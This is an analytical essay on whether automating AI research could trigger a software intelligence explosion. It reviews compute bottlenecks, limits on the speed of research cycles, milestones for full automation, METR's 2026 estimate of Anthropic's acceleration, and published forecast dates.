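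In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reconstructs the argument. In economics, the parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is negative and one input is fixed, output has a ceiling, however much of the other input a company adds. With labour and computing power given equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the current pace. Erdil and Barnett's figure for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast, so ASARA could never achieve the initial speed-up of 8 that Davidson and Houlden take as their median. The ceiling rises to 32, the top of their range, at a ρ of −0.2, and disappears at zero, the value they assume.

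Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value of ρ closer to zero in AI research. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ move towards zero, perhaps because firms reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganize within weeks. He gives the most weight to two other reasons. First, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, partly because of what AI researchers told him about getting more out of the same chips. Second, AI might improve by any of several routes, and a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion only if it held up all of them.

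Davidson also argues that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that the number of those stays fixed. Davidson responds that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a rigid limit. But the number of researchers and the total supply of chips both grew during that decade, and the chip supply would stop growing in the scenario he is defending.

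Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company's ratio of research computing power to staff changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and below 1 when each needs the other. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a hard bottleneck.

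Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis assuming that research requires experiments near the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

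Neither number is strong evidence. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. A year later, Chan and colleagues still thought it was unresolved how large experiments need to be.

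In a Forethought note published four months before the simulation, Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He argues that within this range, the bottleneck makes little difference until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. In the median simulation, however, the AI workforce starts at 900 times the human level and passes that point after seven doublings, in less than three months. The note also calls a ρ of zero "likely a bit too high" and puts the chance of at least five orders of magnitude of progress in a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%. The headline probabilities include no discount for the bottleneck, so the 60% is probably too high.

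### Limits on speed

Even with more labour and more chips, some steps may still take time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the "generation time", which is how long AI takes to complete one round of improving AI. In the standard equations, improvements feed back instantly, and faster-than-exponential growth heads towards infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that when each round takes time, this can happen only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, however much each one achieves.

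Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, since designing, training and testing will always take some time. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened each generation. It would then settle into fast but steady exponential growth if each generation multiplied capability by the same factor, and level off later as software approached its limits. Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes the final slowdown but no minimum generation time. They tested a variant in which companies use some software gains to train faster, and the results barely changed. But in that variant training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no lower limit.

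A minimum time between new systems could slow even the median case. If a new system could join the research only every three months, about the length of a leading training run, the 24 doublings would take about a year instead of seven months, because research would get harder throughout each cycle while the workforce stayed the same. As Chan and colleagues point out, companies could partly avoid this by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run, though nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

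*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis beyond software by adding feedback between fields of research and letting higher economic output fund more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. As Ord points out, a singularity in such a model mainly means that some limit outside the model must take effect before then. The result is therefore better evidence that research in other fields could sustain acceleration than that progress will become unbounded in six years.

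Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the assumption that the penalty for parallel work is constant. A constant penalty of 0.6 means that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell argues that only a finite number can work usefully at any moment, because some experiments must wait for the results of others and somebody has to divide up the work and combine the findings. Better coordination tools raise that number, but developing them also takes research.

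An *r* above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but no longer sufficient. If coordination improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be delayed, or progress may settle at a higher but constant rate. Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their work directly, but he considers this a large one-time gain. In the median simulation, the workforce grows the equivalent of 17 million-fold during the first 24 doublings, far beyond the range in which anyone has measured the penalty. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

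## Judging whether AI research has been fully automated

Forecasters who measure takeoff from ASARA need to know when ASARA has arrived, and there may be no single day on which it obviously does. Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time. Researchers whose tasks are automated can move on to supervising AI agents or to work that AI does badly, so a company can keep all its researchers while AI takes over most of what they used to do. Whether AI could do the rest depends on how research would go without those people, and no company will dismiss its researchers to find out.

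Outsiders see even less because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, and current reporting rules either don't adequately cover that use or don't specify which indicators companies must report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for the nonprofit evaluator METR, concludes that models' skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

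### Imagining the staff gone

Earlier in 2026, Cotra had defined AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary", but it is easier to apply than requiring AI to do "all the work", because people may still be better at a few things. She doesn't specify how long the company would have to keep up this pace, which could matter a good deal because it might run for a month on its former researchers' plans and then stall.

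In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three other milestones, which she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. AI reaches adequacy when it could make some progress, however slowly, without people. Farm machinery has never reached adequacy. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the harvest depends on both people and machines.

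Parity comes when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would, even if people are still better at many important tasks. Supremacy comes when research would go faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders the computer. Cotra places her 25% test somewhat beyond parity.

She doubts that AI research has reached adequacy, because she expects that agents left alone would get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But she isn't certain, since tens of thousands of agents might advance the field a little over several years. Companies could pass this milestone without noticing, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it.

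The AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison for coding alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is parity for one part of the research job. AI could reach it without being better than the engineers at everything they do or choosing what to investigate.

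### One company, five dates

A hypothetical company's research runs at a pace of 100 each year with all its people and all its AI. The table gives invented figures for its pace if it lost either its people or its AI.

| Year | Pace without AI | Pace without technical staff | Milestone first reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | Automated Coder |
| 2 | 35 | 5 | Adequacy |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | Parity |
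| 4 | 10 | 80 | Cotra's 25% test |
| 5 | 5 | 105 | Supremacy |

Judging the Automated Coder takes two more figures because it concerns only coding. Suppose that in year 1, the pace would fall to 50 if the company stopped using AI for coding and to 70 if it lost its human engineers, so it would rather lose the engineers. If it lost all its technical staff, however, research would stop, because AI can't yet decide which experiments are worth running.

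In year 3 the company could truthfully announce that AI mattered more to its research than its staff did, but dismissing the staff would still slow its research by 60%. It reaches ASARA, as Eth and Davidson define it, between years 4 and 5, when AI can substitute for every remote research worker and dismissing them would not slow research at all. A forecaster who timed takeoff from the Automated Coder would report an interval four years longer than one who timed it from supremacy. Another company might reach the milestones in a different order, for instance if its AI could run whole projects badly before it could code well.

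None of these tests specifies how much research AI adds. A company whose AI could barely replace its staff might pass the 25% test while working hardly any faster than before. The 30-by-30 definition, by contrast, requires 900 times as much research labour.

### Measurements from 2026

Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on how much of its work AI does. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to 80%, but this is weak evidence about full automation because people may still decide what the code is for. The 26% of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision is closer to the definition of full automation. But people were more closely involved in the other 74%, and high-level supervision is part of a researcher's job. Davidson's simple formula from 2023 gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times when AI does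 26% of the tasks. If AI has sped up Anthropic's research by much more than that, most of the gain must come from work that people and AI still share.

Other studies measure how well AI does particular kinds of research work. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), among other sources, as evidence that the best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. In 2023, AI could complete only tasks that take people seconds. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. A research project can also last months, and somebody has to divide it into tasks and notice when the plan is wrong.

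Another part of the job is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast update, Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. This evidence bears more directly on full automation than the share of code does, because a company without researchers would need AI to choose its experiments. But P-Zero Research used tasks with verifiable answers, so the result doesn't show that AI could decide what a whole company should work on.

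The pace of progress is a less direct measure, since people, AI or more computing power could each speed it up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to establish how much of the company's acceleration is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

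The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

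Even with inside access, it is hard to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up progress significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the same report, the company considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

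In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that a doubling in the pace of overall progress would imply ten times as much research labour. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Overall progress comes from computing power as well as software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double it. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to ten because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

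Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. This agrees well with Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence for it. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

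If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers already get about as much extra labour from AI as ASARA would supply under Davidson and Houlden's weakest definition. Speeding up software progress two to three times is also at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for ASARA's initial speed-up, which is 2 to 32 times. Yet people still do a good part of the research. AI that helps people a great deal could produce the same pace as AI that has replaced them but is short of chips, so a forecaster can't identify full automation from the pace alone.

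### Whether full automation is the right line to watch

If the pace of progress can double while people still do much of the work, forecasters who wait for full automation may miss the start of the acceleration. METR similarly said in its May review that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues look instead for "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues quote their definition, which is met when AI can accelerate AI progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labour and computing power for training. People can keep working under this definition as long as progress doesn't depend on hiring more of them, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin before full automation.

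By Davidson's simple formula, when AI's share of research tasks rises from 90% to 95%, research goes from 10 times its original pace to 20 times, with the same number of people doing the remaining tasks. If the improvements behind that rise made further ones less than twice as hard to find, progress would accelerate even though people still did 5% of the tasks. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks. Full automation could also happen without self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would slow down if *r* were below 1.

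Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. In September 2026, citing Cunningham and colleagues, they judged that productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the threshold for triggering one, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's assessment two months later doesn't overturn that judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but this doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing.

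Self-sustaining acceleration is probably the better milestone for anyone who wants a warning, but full automation is easier to model. In Chan and colleagues' model, once AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends only on whether *r* is above 1. While people still do some of the work, a modeller also has to know which tasks remain, how much they slow the rest and how quickly AI is taking them over. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they might limit progress.

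Their own calculation therefore starts from full automation, as Davidson and Houlden's does. Davidson and Eth are co-authors, but the paper uses the phrase "full automation of AI R&D" and never the name ASARA.

### Forecasts of the date

Forecasters have published several dates in 2026, for milestones that differ in how much they require.

| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
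| Cotra | By spring 2026 | Research parity | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Research parity | 19% by end of 2027, 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

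Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts are the easiest to compare because they define parity in nearly the same way. Greenblatt counts it as the point at which dismissing all the humans would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. The one-year gap between their dates therefore reflects a real, if small, disagreement. Neither date is a forecast for Cotra's 25% test, which she expects to come later than parity. Greenblatt explained why he had come to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 in a Redwood Research post on software engineering, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The figures in the table come from a summary of that post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, which also gives Cotra's date.

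The Automated Coder forecasts from April, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), can be compared with one another but not with forecasts for the automation of all research. By August, the AI Futures Project favoured a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He thought a company would have an Automated Coder when the speed-up reached 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The result is very sensitive to the starting value. If the speed-up for coding were already 10, which is Cotra's November estimate for research labour as a whole, the remaining growth would take only about five months.

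The November forecast uses a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is looser than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 definition of the same term, which specified the number of copies and their speed. It is still at least as hard to satisfy as parity, because it compares AI with the world's best researchers rather than the company's own staff. The definition therefore can't explain why this forecast is three or four years earlier than Cotra's and Greenblatt's.

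New evidence explains part of the gap. METR's assessment, which came after the other two forecasts, was the biggest single influence on the November forecast. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But in August Kokotajlo already gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so some of the disagreement predates the assessment. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which makes them earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen.

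Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Much of the data comes from one company, which makes this agreement less reassuring. Their main model had also failed badly. They estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, but three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They reran the model using only the simulations that matched the new estimate and got a median of February 2027, but they don't yet know why the original forecast was wrong.

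They also extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and arrived at late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did much the same and found near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. These extrapolations depend on AI taking over the last research tasks about as readily as the earlier ones. A company could follow the trend most of the way and still fall short of ASARA because it needs people for a few remaining tasks.
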